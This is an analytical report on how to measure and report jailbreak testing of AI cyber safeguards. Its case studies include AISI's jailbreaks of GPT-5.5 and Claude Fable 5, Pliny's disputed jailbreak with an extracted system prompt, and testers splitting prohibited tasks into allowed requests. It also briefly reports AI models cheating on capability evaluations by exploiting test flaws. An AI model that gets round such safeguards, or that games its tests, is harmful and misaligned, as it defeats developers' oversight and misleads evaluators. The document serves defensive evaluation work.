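However, the 40% figure is a poor guide to how much of the model's ability a skilled attacker would lose. The researchers adapted jailbreaks meant for single questions, and they say a better adaptation might preserve more ability. Some of the adapted jailbreaks also worked only part of the time, and a real monitor would have flagged between a quarter and three quarters of each run. The figure is also an average over nine jailbreaks, whereas an attacker would use the best one available. OpenAI's experiment tested only the best jailbreak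 from a large search and found almost no loss on tasks that took hundreds of tool calls. The two experiments also used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap between 40% and less than 1%.

Zhu and colleagues found no sign, in the strongest method they tested, that a jailbreak has to damage the model more to evade classifiers better. That method, an automated one that Davies and colleagues had published, got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifier while reducing ability on the question benchmarks by less than 5%. Its most evasive variants did no more damage than the others. The method did much worse in the agent test, which the researchers attribute to how they had set it up there. They recommend that a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.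 That seems right even for long tasks, where the evidence of a large loss is preliminary and OpenAI has already found an exception. A developer claiming a loss should measure it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

### Harm spread over harmless-looking steps

A long task can hide its purpose, so a jailbreak may meet resistance on fewer turns than the multiplication above assumes. An agent that lists the machines on a network, reads a software manual, and writes and tests a script is doing what system administrators do every day. A monitor may have reason to object only to the few turns in which the agent uses the script on somebody else's server.

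If only five turns out of 200 look prohibited, and the attacker has a 95% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of them, the attacker will complete the task 77% of the time. Only the turns at which the safeguards have something to detect protect the developer, and there may be far fewer of these than the dozens to hundreds of turns that OpenAI mentions. An attacker who divides the work sensibly can reduce the number further.

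A monitor that considers the whole conversation can detect some attacks that aren't apparent from any single step. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is an attack, and that a certain kind of step is twice as common in attacks as in honest work. Seeing one such step raises the probability of an attack to only about 1 in 5,000, which is too low for any developer to block a customer. Ten different steps of this kind, if independent, raise it to about 1 in 11, and fifteen raise it to 77%. In practice, the real gain is smaller because the clues overlap: a security engineer on a legitimate job produces many of them together.

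OpenAI's account enforcement extends this to patterns across conversations, and the company says it made Astra's safeguards better at using such context. These patterns are harder to detect when another company builds a product on OpenAI's model, because requests from thousands of people may arrive through one account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can trace a pattern to one person and act against that person alone. If a company omits the identifier, a slow attack is harder to distinguish from other users' requests.

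OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Review after the fact can also come too late, since an agent may finish in an afternoon what a human reviewer looks at the next morning. A test confined to one conversation leaves part of this defence untested. Testers can run the same task once in a single session and once split across several, with account enforcement switched on, and compare how far each run gets before something stops it.

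### Grading a task that stops partway

Many runs end with the task half done, and testers have to decide how to count those runs. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members of the international network of institutes worked on this problem together. AISI posted its account of the exercise in July 2025, so the models involved are old, but the institutes were more interested in methods than in scores.

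Singapore led a set of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages and simulated tools. When a task was malicious, such as finding a fake passport, the agent passed only if it refused outright. Carrying out even part of the task counted as a failure.

That rule suits a test of whether an agent behaves safely, but a jailbreak test also has to measure whether the attacker got what they wanted. Suppose an agent completes four of the five stages of a fraud and then refuses to continue. The safeguards failed because the agent did most of the harmful work, but the attacker also failed because they never received the money. A report with a single column for "success" can record only one of these facts. The value of a partial result to the attacker depends on which stage is missing. An attacker who has a working exploit may be able to do the rest by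 hand, while one who has only a list of targets has gained little.

France's institute suggested also measuring the share of malicious tasks that the agent completes in full, which combines its willingness with its ability. The need for this measure was clearest in the Farsi tests. Agents that started a harmful task often finished it in English but only partly in Farsi. Canada's institute examined the runs and concluded that the agents were no safer in Farsi, but were worse at operating the translated tools. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. A tester who credited the safeguards for those unfinished tasks would overestimate how well the safeguards work.

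Half-finished runs also caused trouble for the AI models that the institutes used as judges. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15–36% of cases and the other in 23–41%. FAR.AI's grader, which assessed only single chat responses, disagreed in 11%. The judges were usually more lenient than people. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user for clarification, which the human graders counted as a failure and some judges as a pass. In one case a judge recognised that the agent had started the task but still recorded an outright refusal. In a jailbreak test, such leniency would make the safeguards look better than they are. The exercise points to writing separate instructions for each kind of task, deciding beforehand how to treat partial completion, and having people check a sample.

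The final outcome can also overstate a jailbreak's success. If a model reaches the end of a task by exploiting a flaw in the test, the jailbreak may get credit for harmful work that the model never did. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Seah and colleagues conclude that the agent's path deserves as much attention as its result. Graders need the complete record of the run to follow that path.

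Testers most need to know why a run ended when they want to measure what the safeguards contributed. In the cybersecurity tests AISI led for the exercise, two openly available models attempted hacking puzzles without any jailbreak or extra safeguards, and they still failed for many reasons. One model gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. The other rarely gave up but often repeated itself until it used up its text allowance. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, a wrong file name in the instructions ruined four out of ten attempts.

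Suppose a tester runs a jailbreak 20 times on a prohibited task. Six runs finish the task. Classifiers block seven, the model refuses partway through three, two stop at a step that is too hard for the model, and two end because a file is missing. The completion rate is 30%, or 33% if the two runs with the missing file are excluded. If the tester reports only that 14 runs failed, the developer may conclude that its safeguards stopped all 14, when they stopped ten.

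### What the trials cost

In the baseline cybersecurity tests, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful runs 28. Across the variations, failed runs typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones. If a jailbreak test follows the same pattern, a tester with 100 failed runs would have over 13,000 messages to review, compared with 100 short answers from 100 failed chat requests.

Running each task only once is unreliable because results vary between attempts. On one benchmark of 79 puzzles, the two models solved 49% and 57% of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others, with the same set-up each time. In the exercise, uncertainty about the average score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not much better than five for estimating it. Testers have more reason to continue past five if they want to know whether a jailbreak can finish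 a particular task at all. If a jailbreak completes a task 30% of the time, three attempts will all fail in about a third of tests, and ten attempts will all fail in fewer than 3%.

Testers can also economise by limiting the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) allowed in each run, but this carries some risk. The exercise allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, or at most about three billion per model for ten attempts at all 119 puzzles. Doubling the allowance produced almost no additional successes. But those models were weaker than recent ones, and AISI later found, in work with Irregular, that testing recent models takes large token budgets. A limit that was ample in 2025 could now end a run before either the jailbreak or the safeguards had failed.

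AISI has built tools to make running tests and reviewing transcripts less expensive. One, optstop, continues testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Another, Transect, helps evaluators follow an agent's work through a long transcript, find what needs a closer look, and check their interpretation against the original text.

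## Reading the result: a universal jailbreak, none found, or partial progress

When the testing window closes, the tester has found a universal jailbreak, nothing, or a method that works only in part. A universal jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. A failed search is weaker evidence, because it shows only that any weakness is not too easy to find. A partial result can be almost as serious as a full jailbreak or hardly matter, depending on what the method lacks.

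### One success

In a test of GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. One such jailbreak is enough to show that the weakness exists, even if many other teams try and fail to find one.

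The six hours are a much poorer guide to how easy such jailbreaks were to find. If the rate of discovery was constant, a first success after six hours is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an average search time of about 1.6 to 240 hours, so AISI may have been lucky or unlucky. Repeated successes narrow this range, so AISI's record of breaking GPT-5.6 in every round is better evidence of ease than any single time, even though OpenAI was changing the system between rounds.

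A successful jailbreak also shows a weakness only in the version that the tester attacked. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's finding, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying how effective the final safeguards were.

### The limit a failed search can set

A failed search cannot prove that no universal jailbreak exists, but it does suggest an upper limit on how often similar searches would succeed. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). At a true rate of one per 1,000 hours, a 1,000-hour search will find nothing 37% of the time. That chance falls to 14% at two per 1,000 hours and 5% at three.

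The conventional 95% upper limit on the discovery rate *r* is the rate at which 1,000 hours of searching would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing. Solving e^(−1,000*r*) = 0.05 gives *r* = 2.996/1,000, or about three discoveries per 1,000 hours. The average search time is 1/*r*, so its corresponding lower limit is about 330 hours.

The calculation for attempts is similar. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of 1,500 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^1,500. That equals 5% when *p* is about 0.2%, or one success in 500 attempts. Dividing three by the number of hours or attempts gives nearly the same answer for any large search without a success.

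These limits allow attackers more success than they seem to. At three discoveries per 1,000 hours, one person working a 40-hour week has an 11% chance of finding a jailbreak that week, and a hundred people working at once would find their first after a little over three hours on average. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, a program that makes 1,000 attempts has a more than 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

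The calculation also makes the developer's safeguards look stronger than the testing shows, because it treats all hours as equal. If beginners with no realistic chance of success put in 900 of the 1,000 hours and experts put in the other 100, the limit that matters is the one for experts, based on their 100 hours alone. That limit is three discoveries per 100 hours, or an average search time of at least 33 hours instead of 330.

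Attempts are rarely independent either. A person who has an idea tries it in many wordings, and if the idea can't work, all of them fail. If 100,000 attempts come from 200 ideas with 500 variations each, the search has in effect run only 200 tests, and the limit is about 1.5% per idea, not 0.003% per attempt.

The formula also assumes that the chance of success is the same in the first hour as in the hundredth, but testers learn as they work. If it takes 50 hours to understand a system well enough to have any chance of breaking it, a thousand people who spend an hour each will find nothing, while one team with 100 hours might succeed. A limit of this kind is therefore best read as applying to further searches by similar people using the same tools on the same system.

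### What a partial result lacks

Findings that count as partial progress vary widely in importance. The most useful way to sort them is by the condition the method failed to meet, because that condition determines who could use the method now and what the tester should try next.

A method that lacks **breadth** works on one task and fails on others. An attacker who wants only that task can already use it. For other attackers, its value depends on how long it takes to adapt. A method that a tester can adapt to a new task in ten minutes is nearly universal in practice, while one that takes a week per task gives the attacker little advantage over starting again. A good follow-up is to give a colleague the method and five unfamiliar prohibited tasks, then time each adaptation.

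Other methods work on every kind of request, but not **reliably**. At a 20% success rate, an attacker with unlimited retries needs five tries on average, which is close to a usable attack. If the developer closes an account after three blocks, only about half of accounts will yield even one answer (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). The tester should therefore repeat the attempts with account enforcement on.

Some jailbreaks produce single answers or a few steps but do not last through a long task. Their usefulness depends largely on whether the attacker can resume the work after a block. If a jailbreak lasts 15 turns and a new session can continue from where the last one ended, a 100-turn task takes seven sessions. But the attacker never finishes if the safeguards block each new session as soon as it receives the earlier work. Testers can run the complete task twice, once ending at the first block and once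 restarting from saved work.

A jailbreak may also get past the safeguards but make the model less capable. If the jailbroken model does worse than the best model the attacker could use without a jailbreak, the attacker has no reason to use it. But a developer shouldn't rely on this loss of capability, which varied widely between jailbreaks in the agent test by Zhu and colleagues. The next test should try several variants of the jailbreak and compare the best one with the strongest freely available model.

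A method that defeats the model's refusals but not the classifiers, or the reverse, does not work alone on the finished product, but it can supply half of a working attack. The tester should combine it with the best known method against the remaining layer and run the combination on the complete system, because two methods that work separately may interfere with each other.

A jailbreak that a tester found with privileged access, such as live classifier decisions, may still work for an attacker who obtains the method but lacks that access. A colleague can quickly check by trying it from an ordinary account. If it works, the only remaining protection is that outsiders have not discovered it yet. If it fails, the tester can remove one piece of inside information at a time to see which one the method depends on.

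When time runs out, the tester doesn't know which condition the method would have failed in the end, but the trend can help. Suppose two methods each work on seven requests out of ten on the last day. One worked on two requests on Monday and five on Tuesday, while the other has been stuck at seven all week. The first probably needs only a few more days. The tester should report the trend and any untried ideas, and the developer should extend the window or let the work continue after release. Until then, the result is "unfinished" rather than "none found".

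### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its cyber safeguards have two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a separate classifier examines whatever the probe flags. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests these safeguards catch.

In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, this public bounty, run with Gray Swan, tested similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The classifier was the same, but Anthropic had trained the probe on Opus 4.8. Entrants had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic estimates took "on the order of" 1,000 hours, or 36 seconds each on average. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself had received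 2,000 submissions, none successful.

The formula would give the 330-hour limit derived above for the public bounty and a limit of 0.15% per submission for the private one. Both limits are weaker than they look. Anthropic acknowledges that entrants could not rewind a conversation after a block and had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks. Identity checks and the private bounty's short duration also reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5.

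The bounty's few successes also suggest that the testers' skill matters a lot. Entrants found two jailbreaks, about one per 500 hours, and each worked on only one of the simpler tasks. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming contractor, used a single strategy to get Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser with Fable's safeguards in place. It had developed the strategy on an earlier version and took five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also broke several simpler tasks with methods that did not work on others. Even allowing for the earlier development, Trajectory probably achieved far more per hour than the average entrant.

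Two other contractors, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of their tasks, though 10a Labs spent only about 20 hours on a single ransomware task. Most of this contract work was again on Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose tasks that its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so when testers failed, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the model.

### What AISI had achieved

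The launch post says that outside organisations had not found a universal jailbreak "on long-form agentic tasks so far", but that AISI "has made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". AISI's statement in the system card gives more detail. Within a few hours of getting access to the final launch safeguards, the testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agentic work, where it "sometimes enabled multiple steps of malicious agentic tool-calls". They could not yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably. AISI was still modifying and testing the attack when Anthropic released the model, and thought the changes might succeed.

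By the conditions above, this jailbreak was unreliable and had not lasted through a long task, and the model launched before AISI could find out whether it would. A developer should take this partial progress seriously, because the testers had gone from single answers to several agentic steps in about two days and still had ideas to try.

Neither document gives the length of the window. The stages AISI describes add up to between two and three days, but the window may have been longer. AISI doesn't say how many people worked on the test, how many questions they asked or what share the model answered. "Sometimes" could mean one run in twenty or one in two, and "multiple steps" could mean 3 or 150 turns of a 200-turn task. The statement doesn't mention how much ability the model kept, or whether the jailbreak would work from an ordinary account.

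AISI explicitly warns against comparing these times with the six hours it needed for GPT-5.5 and concluding that Fable 5 was much stronger. It had to adapt its methods substantially to a new kind of long agentic test, so some of the two days went into preparing the test. It also describes the results as interim findings from a "compressed testing window".

### "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak"

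Soon after launch, a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that red-teaming by governments, private organisations and its own staff had taken "thousands of hours in total" and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. The statement no longer limited this claim to long agentic tasks and did not mention AISI's progress.

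The total can't be turned into a limit like the one for the bounty, because Anthropic didn't break it down by tester, model or version of the safeguards. The outside work with times listed in the system card adds up to roughly 1,100 hours, assuming eight-hour days and one person per team, and most of it was on Opus 4.8. The rest of the total must have come from Anthropic's own teams and from others whose hours the card doesn't list.

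Whether the broader claim was true depends on the definition of a universal jailbreak. The system card defines it as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". In a footnote to the launch post, Anthropic defines it as any prompt, script or harness that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. The withdrawal statement has a looser definition, a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". AISI's jailbreak clearly did not meet the footnote's definition, because a model without safeguards would not have stopped partway through long tasks. AISI might have had a universal jailbreak within hours under a threshold that counts only chat answers, such as FAR.AI's three quarters of the requests in a domain. Outsiders cannot check this, because the share of questions answered is not public.

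Anthropic's evidence does support the more modest claim that Fable 5 was harder to misuse for hacking than its predecessors. In one internal test, an automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model and rewind whenever it was blocked. It completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Anthropic said it expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". AISI's progress after two to three days neither confirms nor refutes this.

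### The public jailbreak claim

Within days of Fable 5's launch, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed to have "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny published screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what was allegedly the model's system prompt (its standing instructions).

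Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. It gave three reasons. The method had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. The rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said it had reviewed recent usage more widely and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards.

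Pliny and Anthropic used the word "jailbreak" for different things. Refusal training is one of the safeguards, so overcoming it is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, though only of one layer. Anthropic's higher standard requires meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, and it is the better test of danger. Based on the published evidence, Pliny's finding did not defeat every layer and probably provided no uplift.

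Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5 when a classifier is triggered, so a user can get a helpful answer to a sensitive question because the safeguards worked. Anthropic tells users when this happens, but a screenshot may not include the notice. Anyone testing such a system has to record which model produced each response.

Still, Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and outsiders could not check which outputs it had attributed to which model. Its review of usage is also weaker evidence if it relied on the same kind of classifier that a successful jailbreak would have fooled. The screenshots are weak evidence of universality too, because they show chosen successes with no count of failures. A neutral tester could have settled most of the dispute by running the method on a withheld query set, with every safeguard on and a log of which model answered. When Anthropic brought Fable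 5 back, it argued for a shared standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is, which would at least have let both sides assess the claim by the same criteria.

### Statements about later models

| Model and release | External safeguard testing that the developer cites | Result as the developer states it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Trajectory Labs, about 100 hours; 10a Labs, about 16 hours plus an automated attacker; Gray Swan, 150 automated attempts per task | One task completed with a method specific to it; no "new" universal strategy |
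| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests; 10a Labs, over 6,700 prompts; Gray Swan, an automated attacker on 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No universal jailbreak; 11 candidate breaks, none of which Anthropic counts as a working exploit by Fable 5.1 alone |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | External jailbreak testing, alongside OpenAI's own | Much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks |

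Testers spent few hours on the two Claude models. Even if every hour had been equally productive, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak would imply an average search time of at least about 25 hours. That is a weak lower limit for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. This evidence is not enough to tell whether the safeguards of Fable 5.1 were stronger or weaker than those of Fable 5.

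Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says Trajectory Labs found no new universal strategies, which could mean that no universal strategy worked or that only old ones did. The contractors also tested an earlier snapshot of the model, though Anthropic is confident that the results carry over. For both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's main conclusion is that it has no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. In its example, such a jailbreak is universal, easy to discover, and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that adds a lot to an attacker's abilities. A universal jailbreak that took an expert a month to find might not qualify, so this is a weaker claim than having no evidence of a universal jailbreak.

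The 11 candidate breaks of Fable 5.1 show how much can depend on who interprets a partial result. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one was permitted work because it involved finding and patching a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had divided a prohibited task into requests that the policy allows. Six of these produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only when a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models would do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If so, the breaks gave an attacker no real advantage. Running the second model alone on the same tasks would test this, but Anthropic does not present its view as the result of such a test.

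Gray Swan's results for Fable 5.1 are easier to interpret because they include the number of questions tried. Its automated attacker got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 dual-use ones. By the rule above, zero successes in 100 tries means that this attacker's success rate on similar harmful questions is likely no higher than about 3%.

OpenAI's claim about Astra is relative to Sol. AISI broke Sol in every round before launch, so Astra could be much more robust and still have universal jailbreaks. OpenAI also checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked and ran new rounds of automated attacks. The first check shows that old repairs have held, but not whether untried methods would work.

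Anthropic's statements no longer include AISI's safeguard results. The system card for Opus 5 includes the institute's capability and alignment tests but not its safeguard tests. AISI also had no part in pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI's absence caused concern inside the institute and the British government. AISI had made more progress against Fable 5 than any other tester Anthropic named, so a report of "none found" means less when AISI did not take part.

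### What a usable report contains

Anthropic could have described its bounty in one longer sentence: in about 100,000 attempts, which it estimates at 1,000 hours, entrants without API access found two task-specific jailbreaks and no universal one in Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's. That version would have given attackers no help, and readers would not have mistaken it for 1,000 hours of testing on Fable 5. More generally, a tester can keep the method secret and still publish:

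- **The system:** the exact model and version of the safeguards, the class of user, which layers were on, and any changes during the window.
- **The testers:** how many there were, their relevant experience, and what they could see or do that an ordinary user could not.
- **The effort:** hours of human work, number of attempts and computing time for each team and version, with estimates marked as estimates.
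- **The standard:** the definition of a universal jailbreak, the size and origin of the query set, the number of tries per request, and who judged the responses.
- **The best result:** the share of requests answered, how often the method worked, how many turns it lasted, how much ability the model kept, and which layers it defeated.
- **The end of the search:** when the testers stopped and why, whether they were still making progress, and what they would have tried next.

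## Reproducing, fixing, retesting and rating a jailbreak

A developer that receives a jailbreak report has to confirm that the method works, decide how urgent the fix is, change the safeguards and test the change. OpenAI commits to much the same sequence for GPT-5.6, saying it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them.

### From report to retest

To reproduce a finding, the developer runs the tester's method on the version the tester attacked. One attempt is rarely enough. If a method works in 30% of attempts, five attempts will all fail 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and the developer may dismiss a real jailbreak. The tester can guard against this by reporting how often the method worked. The developer can also use its own logs to find out which layers let the request through and therefore need repair.

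Triage means deciding which findings to deal with first. A method that works across a whole domain and keeps working through long tasks should come before one that gets a single answer. Many cases are less obvious, so several organisations have proposed severity scales to make these decisions consistent. For the most urgent findings, the developer can block the exact method at once, then work on a better fix.

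The retest starts with the original method. If that method used to work 30% of the time, it would still fail nine times in a row about 4% of the time on an unrepaired system, so a retest needs at least nine attempts to be good evidence of a fix. A method that worked only 5% of the time needs 59 attempts. Testers then try close variants of the method, and the developer runs a set of harmless requests to see how many the new safeguards block.

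*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes that the US government do part of this work. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models, assess the risk and authorise publication.

### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

AISI's six-hour universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic settings. OpenAI reports in the model's April 2026 system card that it then updated the safeguards several times, but that a configuration problem in "the version provided" kept AISI from verifying the final configuration.

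The Decoder's report, based on AISI's findings, gives the same account but places the problem in the deployed version. A fault there could have affected the public as well as the test. OpenAI was in a position to know, and its wording suggests that only AISI's copy had the fault.

At release, a reader could conclude that AISI had broken the safeguards it first tested, that the method also worked in agentic use, and that OpenAI had responded with updates. It was unknown whether the updates had worked. They may have stopped the jailbreak completely or only the wording AISI had reported. A reader also could not tell how serious the original finding was for long tasks, because OpenAI did not publish the number of queries, the length of the agentic tasks or how often the method succeeded.

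OpenAI also writes in the card that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks "from these campaigns". This refers to its separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, so it does not confirm that the configuration blocked AISI's jailbreak. In a later web version of the card, OpenAI left the passage on AISI unchanged and added no result for the final safeguards.

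AISI later succeeded against GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, despite repairs between rounds. This is a reason not to assume that the GPT-5.5 updates were enough, but it is only indirect evidence because GPT-5.6 is a different model with different safeguards.

Before the retest, the two sides could have checked for a configuration problem by running a few requests with known outcomes on both the tester's version and the launch version. Using the same model is not enough. For its capability tests, AISI had a checkpoint (a saved version) of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI called representative of the launch model, but a checkpoint does not determine the settings of the classifiers and monitors around it. If time runs out before launch, the tester can still repeat the test on the released product and publish the result.

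### Stopping one method or removing the weakness

A developer can stop a reported method without removing the weakness that let it work. Suppose the library from the earlier example learns of a wording that gets its chatbot to reveal the endings of novels. It could block that wording (fix A), or it could check every answer for an ending, whatever the question was (fix B). The library tries both, with these invented results:

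| Test | No fix | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings revealed by the reported wording, 50 tries | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Endings revealed by rewordings the library had not seen, 50 tries | 40 | 36 | 2 |
| Harmless questions blocked, out of 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

The unseen rewordings show that fix A left the weakness almost untouched, even though fix A looks slightly better if the library retests only the reported wording. The original tester is well placed to write the rewordings but should give the developer only some of them, because a developer that receives them all in advance can train a classifier to recognise each one.

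A high blocking rate for the reported technique, such as the 99% Anthropic claimed for a classifier it added to Fable 5, is evidence about the first row of such a table. The fall from 10% to 0% in OpenAI's CyberGym experiment is also evidence about that row. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's pre-release fixes to GPT-5.6 also addressed the specific attacks testers had reported, but AISI still expected similar ones.

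The evidence for a repair is better when the developer can explain why the method worked and predict which other attacks the repair will stop. If unseen attacks with the same cause then fail while unrelated ones still succeed, the explanation is probably right. A new search can also test the repair. If experts who found the original jailbreak in six hours spend 60 hours on the repaired system with the same access and find nothing related, the weakness has at least become much harder to exploit. The developer can keep testing later releases against the old method and its variants, since new training may undo the repair.

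Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand all adversarial prompts. The proof implies that some jailbreak will always exist, but not that anyone can find it in six hours or that developers can't block one family of attacks. Google has argued that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Testing a particular repair on unseen variants can show whether it blocks the whole class.

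### The harmless requests that a fix blocks

In the library example, fix B blocks nine times as many harmless questions as before, so a library with an active book club might reject it. AI developers face the same choice at a much larger scale. If a service handles a million harmless requests a day, a classifier that wrongly blocks another 0.5% of them turns away 5,000 a day, perhaps to stop a handful of attackers.

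Anthropic introduced an early version of its classifiers in February 2025. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* reports that in Anthropic's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals by less than 1% and computing costs by nearly 24%.

A single score for both kinds of mistake is much less useful. OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.5 complied with its cyber policy on difficult examples that included both prohibited and legitimate requests. On examples from real use, the rate fell to 92.8%, from 96.4% for GPT-5.4. The model may have answered more harmful requests or refused more harmless ones, but we can't tell which from the combined figure.

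The choice of harmless requests also affects the result. Almost any cyber classifier will let recipes and holiday plans through, so a test made up of everyday questions will make every repair seem to block few harmless requests. The requests should come from legitimate work that closely resembles what the classifier is meant to block. OpenAI's outside advisers on cybersecurity recommended that authorised researchers working on their own systems, open-source code or laboratory set-ups keep access to many tasks, such as reproducing a crash or checking that a patch works.

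Sometimes a harmful request and a useful one are the same. During the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, Willison (2026) published a passage arguing that the disputed prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs. If that is right, no classifier that sees only the request can separate the two uses, and the developer must either accept the risk or limit access to people it has verified.

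### Anthropic's severity scale

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The model for this Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
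|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do as much | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many distinct tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill in using AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack | The user does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
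| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly as easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different kinds of skill. A jailbreak may give a hacking expert valuable help but work only for someone very good at prompting models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because picking out the few correct answers takes the expertise that the model was supposed to provide.

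The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels. CJS-0 is for information only, CJS-1 to CJS-3 are low, medium and high severity, and CJS-4 is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's examples range from a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, at CJS-4, to a harmless demonstration already found in common tutorials, at CJS-0.

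Assessors may use their judgement to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if nobody can fix it soon, or if it becomes much more dangerous when combined with another open finding. The rule prevents a company from calculating "high" and then lowering the rating to "medium". It gives less protection against bias in the four scores, because someone still has to judge how much an expert gains or how easy a technique is to find.

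AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would score high on breadth because it worked on every query. But its discoverability score would be zero while AISI, a trusted reporter, kept the method secret. That seems too low, because experts found the jailbreak in six hours, albeit with inside help, and others may find it independently. An assessor could raise the final level to allow for this but would not have to.

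### Log4Shell in December 2021 and today

Log4Shell, a serious flaw in the Log4j logging component used in many Java programs, became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds the flaw that month, when no other tool or model could, so the capability gain is large. If the technique finds only this one flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which keeps the total down. But Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to raise the level, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable.

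Now suppose a model finds the same flaw today after the same jailbreak. Every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The other axes don't change this rating, even if the jailbreak is public and anyone can use it.

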